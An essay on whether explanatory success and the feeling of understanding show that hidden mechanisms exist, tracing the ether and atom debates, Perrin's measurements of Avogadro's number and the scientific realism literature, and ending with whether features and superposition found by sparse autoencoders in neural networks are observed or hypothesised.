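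It is less clear how this fits with people's liking for extra detail. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* also cites work by Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations with more causes. In the first experiment in *Plural Causes*, people favoured the explanation that named the most causes, but in the second they sometimes preferred one that named two events to one that named three. The article suggests that people want to hear both what happened and what the outcome depended on, and that a long list can mislead them about the latter. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* examines whether people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains.

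In 2017, Michael Pacer and Lombrozo distinguished between counting all the causes in an explanation and counting only those it leaves unexplained. Their participants' preferences followed the second count. Putting a receptor between opium and sleep doesn't raise this count, because the opium causes the receptor's state and is still the only unexplained cause. Two separate diseases count as two. People could therefore prefer one disease to two and still welcome any number of intermediate links, including useless ones like vigour.

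### Is the feeling of understanding evidence?

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argued that both scientists and laypeople are wrong to treat the fact that an explanation "feels right" as a sign that it is correct. He attributed much of that feeling to two biases that have little to do with truth.

The first reason is hindsight. Before Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an outcome had happened, they remembered giving it a higher chance than they actually had. After three to six months, 84% showed this kind of bias. Anyone who explains an event already knows how it turned out, so the explanation can make the outcome seem more predictable than it was.

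The other bias Trout describes is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people which of the possible causes of death was the most frequent in the United States, and what odds they would give that their answers were correct. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right 73% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists make similar errors when they state how accurately they have measured the constants of nature. Trout thought the feeling of understanding is particularly harmful because people stop looking for alternatives once an explanation feels right.

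Ptolemy felt sure that the earth was at the centre of the universe, and he was wrong. Copernicus had much the same feeling about the sun, and wrote that the mind shudders at the alternatives to putting it at the centre. People can also know things without any feeling of certainty. In experiments on speech, listeners recognised words faster in voices they had heard before, though they did not know they had been learning the voices.

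Trout gives strong reasons not to treat the feeling of understanding as proof, but his evidence doesn't support his further claim that the feeling isn't even positively correlated with the accuracy of explanations. In the figures he cites, people were overconfident, but those who were more certain were also right more often. The questions about causes of death also asked for facts, not explanations. Trout sees no reason why explanations should be different, and Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that people judge their ability to explain even less accurately than their knowledge of facts.

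The role of hindsight is also uncertain. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, list the ease of understanding a past event as one cause of the bias. People who find an outcome easy to explain conclude that it was likely all along. If so, the feeling of understanding causes some of the hindsight bias, as well as resulting from it. But Roese and Vohs do support Trout's worry about stopping too soon, because they say the bias can lead people to fix on one causal explanation and neglect other reasonable ones.

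Others reply that a feeling can be useful even if it isn't evidence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the satisfaction of explaining something to an orgasm. Sexual pleasure doesn't guarantee conception, but it gets animals to mate, and in her view the pleasure of explanation likewise gets people to build theories. Keil suggests more modestly in *Running on Empty* that although children and adults retain few details of the mechanisms they want to hear about, their interest may help them learn broad causal patterns and judge which experts to trust. Losing the feeling can also help. In an earlier experiment by Meyers's group, people who had just failed to explain how an economic issue works moved their opinions further towards those of economists than towards those of the general public.

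Trout could accept all this, because he denied only that the feeling is a sign of truth. When de Regt accused him of dismissing understanding itself, Trout answered in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had misread him. The reply about motivation is also better at explaining why people start an inquiry than why they should trust its result. The wish for understanding keeps them searching, but once they feel they have it, they have less reason to go on. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) therefore recommends checks that don't depend on the feeling. Researchers can publish their predictions before they collect data, and write their theories as formal models, so that gaps show up even when the theory feels complete.

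### Were the critics of hypotheses right?

Reid complained that people are naturally fond of hypotheses and accept them too easily. The experiments support his claim that people accept them too easily. An explanation can become more acceptable when it includes irrelevant information about the brain, refers to smaller parts, or uses a name that explains nothing. The experiments only partly support his claim about natural fondness, because people also prefer one hidden cause to two, even when two are more likely.

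Reid went further and held that guesses about hidden causes are almost always wrong. The experiments can't settle whether he was right, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 90% of correct mechanisms and 60% of incorrect ones feel right. If half of all proposed mechanisms are correct, then out of every 100, 45 correct ones and 30 incorrect ones will feel right, so a mechanism that feels right has a 60% chance of being correct. If only 10 in 100 are correct, then 9 correct ones and 54 incorrect ones will feel right, and the chance falls to 14%.

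Experiments like Weisberg's help us estimate how often bad explanations satisfy people. We can't use them to estimate how many of the mechanisms scientists propose are real, because the experimenters wrote the explanations and decided how many would be bad. To find that out, someone would have to check how many of the mechanisms scientists have proposed turned out to be real.

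## Does explanatory success show that the hidden mechanism exists?

In 1890 many physicists thought the ether, the substance supposed to carry light, was at least as real as atoms. Nobody had seen either, and both explained a great deal. Within about thirty years nearly all physicists believed in atoms, and most had given up the ether. If explanatory success shows that a hidden mechanism exists, we need to know how the success of atoms differed from that of the ether, and whether anyone could have noticed the difference at the time.

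### A bright spot in a shadow

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a Paris Academy of Sciences prize. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out from Fresnel's mathematics that the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. According to *Getting rid of the Ether* (Torretti, 2007), he hoped this result would embarrass Fresnel. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from the centre of the shadow, so waves that bend round the edge arrive there in step and reinforce each other. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and saw the spot.

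Sound is a wave in air, and physicists assumed that light also had to be a wave in something. This medium, the ether, had to fill the space between the stars and penetrate glass and water. It also had to resemble a solid. Fresnel had explained polarised light by supposing that light waves vibrate from side to side, and such waves don't travel through the inside of a fluid, because a fluid doesn't spring back when its layers slide past each other. Yet the planets moved through the ether without slowing down. Its defenders compared it to pitch, which shatters under a hammer but flows slowly if left alone.

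The Cambridge philosopher William Whewell thought predictions like Poisson's were strong evidence for a theory. He wrote that such a coincidence "cannot be the work of chance, but implies some large portion of truth" in the theory's principles. He was even more impressed when a theory designed to explain one kind of fact also explained another, which he called "consilience".

John Stuart Mill disagreed in *A System of Logic* (1843). He said that successful predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientists. If light already behaves like vibrations in an elastic fluid in many ways, he argued, we should not be surprised when it does so in one more. This shows at most that light and such vibrations obey some of the same laws. Mill added that two conflicting hypotheses can often explain the same facts, and that there are probably many others we are not equipped to think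 of.

Whewell replied with a version of Descartes and Hartley's argument from codes. If someone copies a long inscription whose last few letters are covered, and guesses those letters correctly, he must have understood the inscription, because copying the visible letters would not have revealed the covered ones.

This is a good reply if the prediction came from the theory as a whole, but Torretti points out that the ether was not a premise in the calculation of the bright spot. Fresnel needed to assume only that light from different points adds up or cancels out as waves do. The ether reassured people that the waves had a medium. Whewell himself listed a detailed theory of the ether by the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy among several "precarious hypotheses". The prediction supported the wave theory, as Whewell argued, but Mill was right that it didn't establish the ether.

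### How physicists lost the ether

The ether did figure in another of Fresnel's successes. He supposed that a transparent body contains extra ether and carries the extra part along when it moves. Light inside a moving body should then travel at

c/n + v × (1 − 1/n²)

where c is the speed of light in empty space, v is the speed of the body, and n is its refractive index (how many times more slowly light travels in the body at rest). For water n is about 1.33, so water flowing at 7 metres a second should speed light up by only 3. Hippolyte Fizeau confirmed this in 1851 by sending light through water flowing in opposite directions. Around 1900 Henri Poincaré said that the experiment makes us feel we are touching the ether with a finger.

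Fresnel's formula turned out to follow from other theories too. Hendrik Lorentz derived it from an ether that doesn't move at all. Einstein's special theory of relativity gives it without any ether, to within a tiny correction. In relativity, speeds u and v in the same direction combine to

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

and if we put c/n for u, we get Fresnel's formula whenever v is small compared with c. The success that seemed to put the ether within reach came from how speeds combine.

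In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the earth's motion through the ether. The earth moves round the sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so light should take slightly longer to make a round trip along the direction of motion than an equally long trip across it. With a light path of 11 metres each way, turning the apparatus 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern of light and dark bands by 0.4 of a band. The shift they found was less than a twentieth of that, and probably less than a fortieth.

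George FitzGerald and Lorentz saved the ether by supposing that moving objects shrink in the direction of motion by just the amount needed to hide the effect of their motion through the ether. By 1904 Lorentz had a theory in which no experiment could detect this motion. Einstein's 1905 theory made exactly the same predictions, and he called the ether "superfluous". No experiment refuted Lorentz's final version, and some physicists were slow to give it up. In 1909 J. J. Thomson, who had discovered the electron, still said that the ether was as essential to us as the air we breathe.

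### Atoms before 1905

John Dalton's atomic theory (1808) had a different weakness. A chemist can measure that 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to form water. If a particle of water contains one atom of each, an oxygen atom is 8 times as heavy as a hydrogen atom, but if it contains two atoms of hydrogen and one of oxygen, the oxygen atom is 16 times as heavy. Chemists couldn't tell from the weights alone which was right. Later hypotheses determined these ratios, but not the mass of any single atom. To calculate that, chemists needed Avogadro's number, N, the number of molecules in a mole.

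The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach thought science should describe experience as economically as possible. He accepted atoms as a mathematical aid but objected to believing in things that nobody could perceive and that supposedly had properties unlike those of any known body. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to replace atoms with energy. He argued that the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards, so if the world were only atoms in motion, a tree could turn back into a seed.

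Van Fraassen (2008) points out in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that Ostwald's side postulated new kinds of energy that were just as hard to observe as atoms, so the dispute wasn't simply about whether to allow unobservable things. He also defends the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, whom philosophers often quote as wishing to erase the word "atom" from science. Dumas was complaining that his measurements of vapours gave inconsistent atomic weights. In the sentence before the quoted one, he had said that what chemists call atoms are really groups of molecules.

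### Counting grains and flashes

The botanist Robert Brown reported in 1827 that microscopic particles in water never stop jiggling. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, credits Louis-Georges Gouy with showing in 1888 that the usual explanations fail. The motion continued at night in a country cellar, so passing traffic didn't cause it. Reducing the light a thousandfold made no difference. Neighbouring grains moved independently, so currents weren't carrying them. The remaining suggestion was that water molecules strike the grains unevenly from different sides.

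Jean Perrin turned this into a measurement. He supposed that a grain in water behaves like a very large molecule, with the same average energy of motion. If so, grains should become sparser with height, just as the air does, but within a fraction of a millimetre instead of several kilometres. The formula is

ln(n₀/n) = N × w × h / (R × T)

where n₀ and n are the numbers of grains at two levels, h is the height between them, and w is a grain's weight minus the upward push of the water. R and T are the constant and the temperature in the gas law.

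In one series Perrin used grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, about 0.42 thousandths of a millimetre across. For every 100 grains at the lowest level, he counted 47, 22.6 and 12 at levels 30, 60 and 90 thousandths of a millimetre higher. Each grain weighed about 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ newtons in water. At about 20°C, the first and last counts give

N = ln(100/12) × 2,436 / (8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ × 9 × 10⁻⁵), or about 7.1 × 10²³

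Radioactivity provided a very different method. Alpha particles are helium atoms with an electric charge. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger counted those from radium, partly by the flashes they make on a screen, and found that each gram emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ a second. In an ordinary sample, three products of the radium each emit the same number, so the total is four times as large, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ helium atoms a day for each gram of radium. James Dewar had measured the helium gas that collects in a day as 0.37 cubic millimetres. A mole of gas fills 22.4 litres, so it must contain about 7.1 × 10²³ atoms. Perrin noted that this calculation appeared only after he had published his own results, so neither could have influenced the other.

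These are some of the values Perrin collected:

| Phenomenon | N (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases, with van der Waals's equation | 6 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 7.05 |
| Distance that grains wander | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Electric charge on water droplets | 6 to 9 |
| Total charge of alpha particles from radium | 6.2 |
| Helium from radium | 7.1 |
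| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

Perrin's preferred figure, 7.05 × 10²³, was about 17% higher than the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³, and some of the ranges are very wide. But it is hard to see why methods involving resin, radium and the colour of the sky would agree even this well if there were no molecules to count.

Agreement of this kind can mislead if scientists look for errors only when their results disagree. In his doctoral dissertation, Einstein estimated N from the viscosity of sugar solutions, and his value was much too low. When new experiments in Perrin's laboratory conflicted with his formula, Einstein had someone check the algebra, which contained a mistake. *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* gives his corrected value as 6.56 × 10²³. Perhaps nobody would have found the mistake if the wrong formula had happened to give 6.5 × 10²³.

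Ostwald changed his mind about atoms. In a preface dated November 1908, he wrote that scientists now had experimental evidence that matter is grained, citing the counting of gas ions and the work on Brownian motion. Mach seems never to have been convinced.

### Could anyone have told them apart?

Surprising predictions don't distinguish mechanisms that exist from those that don't, since the ether theory made many. In 1862 James Clerk Maxwell used purely electrical measurements to calculate the speed of waves in a mechanical model of the ether. His result was within 1.5% of the measured speed of light.

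The clearer difference is that physicists could never pin down the ether's own properties. In an elastic solid, side-to-side waves travel at a speed of

√(stiffness / density)

so the speed of light fixes only the ratio between the two. Fresnel held that the ether in glass is denser than in empty space but equally stiff. James MacCullagh held that it is equally dense but differs in stiffness, and he too could derive the correct laws of reflection. Cauchy produced two theories of light in crystals and three of reflection within ten years, and most of them contradicted each other even though nearly all gave correct or almost correct formulas. Fresnel's dragged ether had a further problem. The refractive index differs slightly from colour to colour, so a moving piece of glass would have to carry along a different amount of ether for each one.

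In his reading of Perrin, van Fraassen holds that a good empirical theory must meet two demands, which he takes from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Each important quantity in the theory must be measurable in some way, with the theory's help, and different ways of determining it must give the same value. The ether's density and stiffness never met the first demand, but the number of molecules in a mole met both after Perrin's work.

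This was visible before Einstein, but it would not have led anyone to accept atoms in 1890. The kinetic theory did not then meet the second demand, because different measurements implied incompatible values for some of its quantities, including how far molecules travel between collisions. A cautious physicist would have withheld belief from both atoms and the ether, which seems right given the evidence at the time.

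On van Fraassen's view, Perrin completed a century of work on connecting the kinetic theory's quantities to measurement, and showed that physics didn't need a rival approach. Van Fraassen doesn't conclude that Perrin proved atoms exist. Each calculation of Avogadro's number takes some of the kinetic theory for granted, so someone who doubts the theory can't treat the results as neutral evidence for it. Perrin himself began by assuming that matter consists of molecules.

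Van Fraassen supports this with a passage near the end of Perrin's memoir. Perrin wrote that we should always be able to describe visible things without mentioning invisible ones, and showed how. If one law gives N in terms of the grains in an emulsion, and another gives N in terms of radium, we can set the two expressions equal. This eliminates N and leaves a testable relation between the grains and radium.

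The instrumentalist can therefore accept all of Perrin's results without accepting atoms. But the nine rows of the table yield 36 such relations, one for each pair of rows, and someone who rejects molecules has no reason to expect any of them. Perrin drew a realist conclusion in the same passage, writing that we become aware of the underlying molecular reality when we discover such relations.

The defender of atoms can also answer the point about assumptions with the calculation from helium, which doesn't treat a grain as a large molecule. The three values from the motion of grains all depend on that assumption, so they could all be wrong together. It would be a strange accident if two mistaken assumptions, one about resin grains and one about radium, gave nearly the same number.

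How much the agreement between measurements of Avogadro's number, N, proves depends on what N describes. The agreement supports the claim that a mole of gas contains a definite number of pieces, because N is the number of those pieces. It doesn't support Perrin's picture of molecules as hard elastic balls, which physicists soon gave up. Electrical and optical measurements also agreed on the speed of light, but this didn't establish that the ether existed, because many different kinds of thing could travel at that speed.

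### Would success be a miracle?

Hilary Putnam generalised this sort of reasoning in 1975. He wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". He argued that if there were no atoms, electrons or genes, it would be astonishing that theories about them predict so much so accurately. Philosophers call this the no-miracles argument.

Van Fraassen replied in 1980 that success needs no such explanation. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones that remain are bound to be successful, just as the species that survive are those that coped with their predators. This explains why our current theories have succeeded so far, but not why a theory chosen for its fit to old facts also correctly predicts new ones, as Fresnel's did.

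The base-rate problem that arose with the feeling of understanding arises here too. If 1 proposed theory in 100 is true, and a surprising test would be passed by every true theory but only 1 false theory in 20, a theory that passes has only a 17% chance of being true. So the no-miracles argument works only if true theories aren't too rare among those proposed.

In 1981 Larry Laudan listed a dozen theories that had been successful in their time, although scientists now think that their central posits don't exist. The list includes crystalline spheres, the humours of ancient medicine, phlogiston, caloric, vital forces and two kinds of ether. He guessed that successful theories whose posits we now reject outnumber those whose posits we still accept by about six to one.

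Many items on the list are weak. The humours made no surprising predictions that anyone could check. Chemists held that a burning metal loses phlogiston, even though the metal gains weight. Votsis (2024) recounts in *Taking up space* that some answered that phlogiston has negative weight. This answer is no more impressive than the adjustments Le Sage made to his corpuscles. If we count only theories that made predictions like Poisson's, a few cases remain, and the ether of light is the hardest of them for realists to explain away.

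Laudan's list of successful false theories also doesn't show what proportion of false theories succeed, as Peter Lewis pointed out in 2001. If scientists had proposed thousands of false theories and only a dozen had done well, success would still be a good sign of truth. Nobody has drawn a random sample of past theories and counted how many of the false ones succeeded.

Kyle Stanford avoids some of this difficulty by looking at theorists instead of theories. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argues that scientists often support a hypothesis by ruling out its rivals. This is reliable only if they have thought of the serious rivals, and he finds that they repeatedly had not. Darwin, for example, supposed that parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the same parts in the child. He doesn't seem to have considered that parent and child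 might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford concludes that our own best theories probably have rivals that nobody has thought of.

The ether fits this argument only partly, because an alternative had already been proposed. Poincaré reasoned that light takes years to arrive from a star, so in between it must be somewhere, supported by something material. He seems not to have conceived of an alternative, but Michael Faraday had suggested in 1846 that light might be a vibration in lines of force, with no ether. Most physicists did not take up Faraday's idea, which they thought less intelligible than a solid ether that planets can pass through.

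Stanford's argument also applies less to modest claims than to detailed ones. There are countless possible theories of what atoms are like, and we may have missed most of them. But the claim that ordinary matter comes in a definite number of very small pieces has only one alternative, its negation.

### Using atoms without believing in them

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism offers a way to accept science without settling any of this. London Review of Books' *The Scientific Image* reports that he defines scientific realists as people who read theories literally and for whom accepting a theory means believing that it is true. Van Fraassen also reads theories literally rather than treating "atom" as shorthand for observations, so he avoids the difficulties with definitions that Hempel discussed. But he thinks that accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate,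 meaning that everything it says about observable things is true.

A constructive empiricist can work in a laboratory, talk about molecules and use them to explain why a tyre gets harder in the heat. She treats explanation as a reason to use a theory, not a reason to believe it. She still takes a risk when she believes that a theory is empirically adequate, because the theory must then be right about everything observable, anywhere and at any time, including events that nobody will ever witness. Van Fraassen acknowledges that this goes as far beyond our evidence as truth does. The constructive empiricist sees no need to take the further risk of believing what the theory says about things that nobody could observe.

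The philosopher Penelope Maddy objects that this makes Perrin's achievement hard to describe. She thinks scientists already believed that atomic theory fitted the phenomena, and that Perrin gave them a reason to think it true. Van Fraassen answers that the theory didn't fit the phenomena, since it got the heat capacities of gases wrong, and that scientists don't usually distinguish between believing a theory and thinking it a good basis for research. He may be right about most scientists, but Ostwald's statement that matter is grained seems to be about matter, not research.

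Constructive empiricism also depends on a distinction between observable and unobservable things. Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could perceive it unaided in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could fly there and see them. An electron is unobservable, even if it leaves a visible track in a cloud chamber.

Perrin's grains are an awkward case for van Fraassen's constructive empiricism. The naked eye can make out things about a tenth of a millimetre across, and the grains Perrin counted were more than 200 times smaller. By van Fraassen's standard they are unobservable, so a constructive empiricist has no more need to believe in them than in the molecules that push them. She need only believe what the theory says about the images people see in microscopes. But Perrin made the grains himself by mixing gamboge with water, and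 he also made larger ones. If we imagine grains of steadily increasing size, from his smallest to ones visible to the naked eye, it is hard to see why we should start believing in them only at a tenth of a millimetre.

Van Fraassen can reply that a vague distinction can still be real. There is no exact number of hairs at which someone becomes bald, yet some people clearly are bald. This answers the charge that the distinction between observable and unobservable doesn't exist, but it doesn't show why the limits of human eyesight should also limit what it is reasonable to believe.

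Ian Hacking gave a further reason to trust microscopes. Technicians draw a grid with a letter in each square, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and make the tiny grid out of metal. Under a microscope, we see the same grid and letters. We know the grid is there because we made it, and several kinds of microscope based on different physical principles all show it. Van Fraassen could still say that this proves only that the images agree, but he would then have to deny that we can know what we made when it is too small to see.

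### Believing part of a theory

Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that we should believe in the things we can use as tools, even if we doubt the theories about them. He became convinced when he heard about an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, and concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real." The ether never passed this test, because nobody used it to do anything. The case for atoms was strong by the same test by 1909, when Rutherford's laboratory was firing alpha particles at gold foil in experiments that later led him to the atomic nucleus.

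Hacking's test may be too strict, because we can't manipulate distant stars or dinosaurs. It may also be too generous, because eighteenth-century chemists who warmed one body with another believed they were manipulating caloric. To say they were not, we need some theory of what heat is, and Hacking had hoped to avoid relying on theories.

John Worrall proposed in 1989 that we should believe in a theory's structure, meaning the relations its equations describe, but not in its account of what stands in those relations. Fresnel's equations specify how much light glass reflects at each angle. For light that strikes the surface head-on, the fraction is

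((n − 1) / (n + 1))²

which comes to 4% for glass with a refractive index of 1.5. Fresnel derived his equations from vibrations of the ether. The same equations follow from Maxwell's theory, with electric and magnetic fields in place of the vibrations, and physicists still use them. On Worrall's view, Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure. This is close to Mill's remark that light and vibrations might share some of their laws.

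The example is unusually favourable, because old equations more often survive only as approximations. The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we claim only that *some* relations with a certain structure hold among hidden things, the claim is true of almost any collection with enough members, because we can always define relations that have that structure. The Ramsey sentence about thirsty rats was similarly true whenever the observable regularity held. To avoid this objection, Worrall has to say something about which relations he means, and that is already a claim about the nature of the hidden things.

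In *Scientific Realism* (1999), Stathis Psillos argues that we should believe in the parts of a theory that its successful predictions depend on. The ether was not a premise in the calculation of the bright spot, so the success of that prediction gave no reason to believe in the ether. Psillos argues similarly that the caloric theory's best predictions didn't require heat to be a fluid.

Maxwell's calculation of the speed of light is harder for Psillos to explain, because Maxwell first obtained it from a model in which the ether contained spinning vortices. Two years later, he derived it again without the model. He still believed in an ether, but the second derivation didn't depend on the ether's structure. Psillos can therefore say that the model helped Maxwell discover the result but wasn't needed to support it.

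Stanford objects that such judgements can only be made in hindsight. We know that the ether was unnecessary because later physics succeeded without it. Kelvin and Maxwell, who understood the theory as well as anyone, thought that waves without a medium made no sense. If they couldn't tell which parts of their theory were responsible for its success, it is doubtful that we can tell for ours. The objection is serious, but someone in 1818 could have checked, without hindsight, whether Fresnel's calculation used the density of the ether.

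### Explaining without proving

Votsis thinks explanatory success can matter to science even if it isn't evidence, whereas most of these positions assume it can't. He argues that the ether was worth positing even though it doesn't exist, because it began as a name for an unknown cause and led physicists to add details until they could test it. If nobody had proposed the ether, Michelson and Morley could not have looked for the earth's motion through it.

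Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, goes further and treats explanation as an aim of science in its own right. Scientists seek truths that explain things, not just any truths. Nobody wants an exact record of where every leaf in a neighbourhood of Pittsburgh has fallen. But the fact that a hypothesis would explain a lot if it were true doesn't make it more likely to be true. Woodward compares this with prediction, where it would be very useful if we could predict schizophrenia from a few genes, but that is no reason to think we can. In fact, a very large number of genes each have a small effect.

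On this view, scientists look for hypotheses that would explain a phenomenon, then for evidence that rules out all but one. Woodward calls the second step inference to the only explanation, as opposed to inference to the best explanation. He cites J. J. Thomson, who wrote that he could see "no escape" from the conclusion that cathode rays are charged particles. Thomson was claiming that no other hypothesis fitted his results, not that particles explained them in a more satisfying way.

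Gouy's work on Brownian motion fits this description well. He eliminated disturbances from traffic, light and currents and found that the jiggling continued, rather than arguing that molecules explained it beautifully. Nobody did the same for the ether. To infer a medium from the behaviour of light, physicists would have had to rule out waves that need no medium, but they dismissed that possibility without testing it.

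Woodward also disagrees with van Fraassen about the aim of science. He holds that we often can't explain observable events without positing the unobservable things they depend on, so a scientist who wants explanations can't be content with empirical adequacy. But his method of eliminating rivals is open to Stanford's objection that we may not have thought of them all. Gouy, for example, could test for traffic because he had thought of it. Unlike elimination alone, the agreement between Perrin's methods helps answer this objection, because an unknown rival to molecules would have to explain why experiments on resin and radium give the same number.

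## Are the features and circuits of neural networks observed or hypothesised?

Perrin had to infer the number of molecules from experiments on resin grains and radium, because nobody could see a molecule. An artificial neural network, by contrast, is a computer program, and anyone with a copy can print out every number in it. Yet researchers explain what networks do in terms of "features" and "circuits", and they disagree about whether networks really contain them.

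A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and often replaces a negative total with 0. The output is called the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights: a program adjusts them little by little until the network does its task well, so nobody decides what a particular neuron should respond to.

If two neurons have activations of 3 and 4, we can plot them as the point (3, 4). A direction is an arrow of length 1 on the same plot. To measure how far the point lies along the arrow, we take their dot product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For the arrow (0.6, 0.8), this gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, so the sum is longer, but the method is the same.

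A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog in a picture, that researchers think a neuron or direction represents. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that they think carries out one computation, such as combining ears and a snout into a dog's head.

The 5 in the example only summarises the two activations, so it is what MacCorquodale and Meehl call an intervening variable. A researcher who claims that the arrow represents dogs, and that later neurons use it to determine the breed, is proposing a hypothetical construct, because she could be wrong even if she has read every number correctly. We observe the activations, but any division of them into features is a hypothesis.

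Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, who founded much of this research, as saying that a large part of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Presumably he meant features that nobody has a method for picking out, since the weights and activations can be observed. It is also hard to define a feature without assuming that features exist. One proposed definition is that a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably have a neuron dedicated to. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that this definition takes both the properties and the neurons for granted.

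### More features than neurons

Researchers first hoped that each neuron would represent one thing, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers called these neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing features as overlapping directions.

Suppose that a network has only two neurons but has to record whether a picture contains something red, something round and something striped. It can use three arrows at 120 degrees to one another:

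- red: (1, 0)
- round: (−0.5, 0.87)
- striped: (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these arrows is −0.5. The activations for a picture are the sum of the arrows for whatever it contains, and later neurons check for each property by taking the dot product with its arrow:

| In the picture | Reading for red | Reading for round | Reading for striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
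| Red and round | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one property present, the scheme works perfectly if later neurons replace negative readings with 0. Superposition causes interference when more properties are present. With two, their readings are half what they should be, and with three, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

Interference matters little if the properties are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 3 pictures in 10,000 contain two or more of them, compared with half of all pictures if each appears in 50%. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports a matching pattern in small artificial networks, where the most common and most important features get their own neurons and rarer ones share.

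Interference is also much weaker in larger networks. Two randomly chosen arrows in a space of 4,096 neurons typically have a dot product of about 1/64, or 0.016, in size. Even if 64 other features are present at full strength, they usually change a reading by only about 0.125. A network of that size therefore has room for far more than 4,096 features, as long as only a few are present at a time.

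However, polysemantic neurons aren't proof of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways they can arise. The simplest is a rotation, as in factor analysis. If two neurons store "red" along (0.71, 0.71) and "round" along (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both properties. But there are only two features for two neurons, and their directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

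### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

If superposition is right, researchers cannot recover the arrows by studying neurons one at a time. The usual tool for recovering them is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) used one on a very small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their best-known dictionary had 4,096 items.

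Let x be the list of activations. The autoencoder first calculates a list f, which contains the strength of each dictionary item, and then uses f to build a copy of x, written x̂:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W f + b

ReLU means "replace negative numbers with 0". Wₑ and W are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Each column of W is the direction of one item and has length 1. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the average of the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

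‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term measures how badly the copy matches the original. The second penalises strong or numerous items, and the researcher chooses λ to set how much this matters. (Without the fixed length of 1, training could avoid the penalty by making the arrows longer and the strengths smaller.)

Some of the method's results follow from this set-up whatever the network is like. The dictionary has 4,096 items because someone chose that number. Only a few are active at once because of the penalty, and each item is a direction because W allows nothing else. None of this is evidence that the network stores features in superposition, which is the assumption the method starts from, as *Methodological disaster zone* explains. Other results could have turned out differently. A few active items might not have been enough to reproduce the activations accurately,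 people might not have been able to describe what activates an item, and changing an item might have had no effect on what the network does.

The penalty can also add items to the dictionary that the network doesn't have. When a picture is both red and round, the activations in the earlier example are (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two arrows. A dictionary with the three original arrows needs two items at strength 1 to reproduce this point, so the penalty is 2λ. Because the point is 1 unit from the origin, a dictionary with a fourth arrow pointing at it can reproduce it equally well with one item at strength 1, for a penalty of λ.

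If the dictionary has room for a fourth item, training will therefore favour one for "red and round". Someone who looked at the pictures that activate it would find tomatoes and cherries and give it a sensible name, even though the network was built to store only three properties. So being easy to name is weak evidence that an item is one of the network's own units.

Autoencoders have also had successes that this doesn't explain away. InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014, has neurons that respond to curves at various angles, but some angles are missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for some of the missing angles. The penalty rewards sparse descriptions in general and doesn't specifically reward curves at those angles.

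### The neuron for cats and cars

The most famous polysemantic neuron, also from InceptionV1, responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Olah, Nick Cammarata and others described it in their 2020 article *Zoom In*, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. They could see nothing that all three had in common and took the neuron as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a unit.

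People considered whether cats and cars might share a property that the neuron detects. *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of "sleekness". If the neuron detected sleek things, images of snakes and ferrets should also activate it strongly. According to that article, researchers ran experiments like this and found that such neurons respond only to cats and cars.

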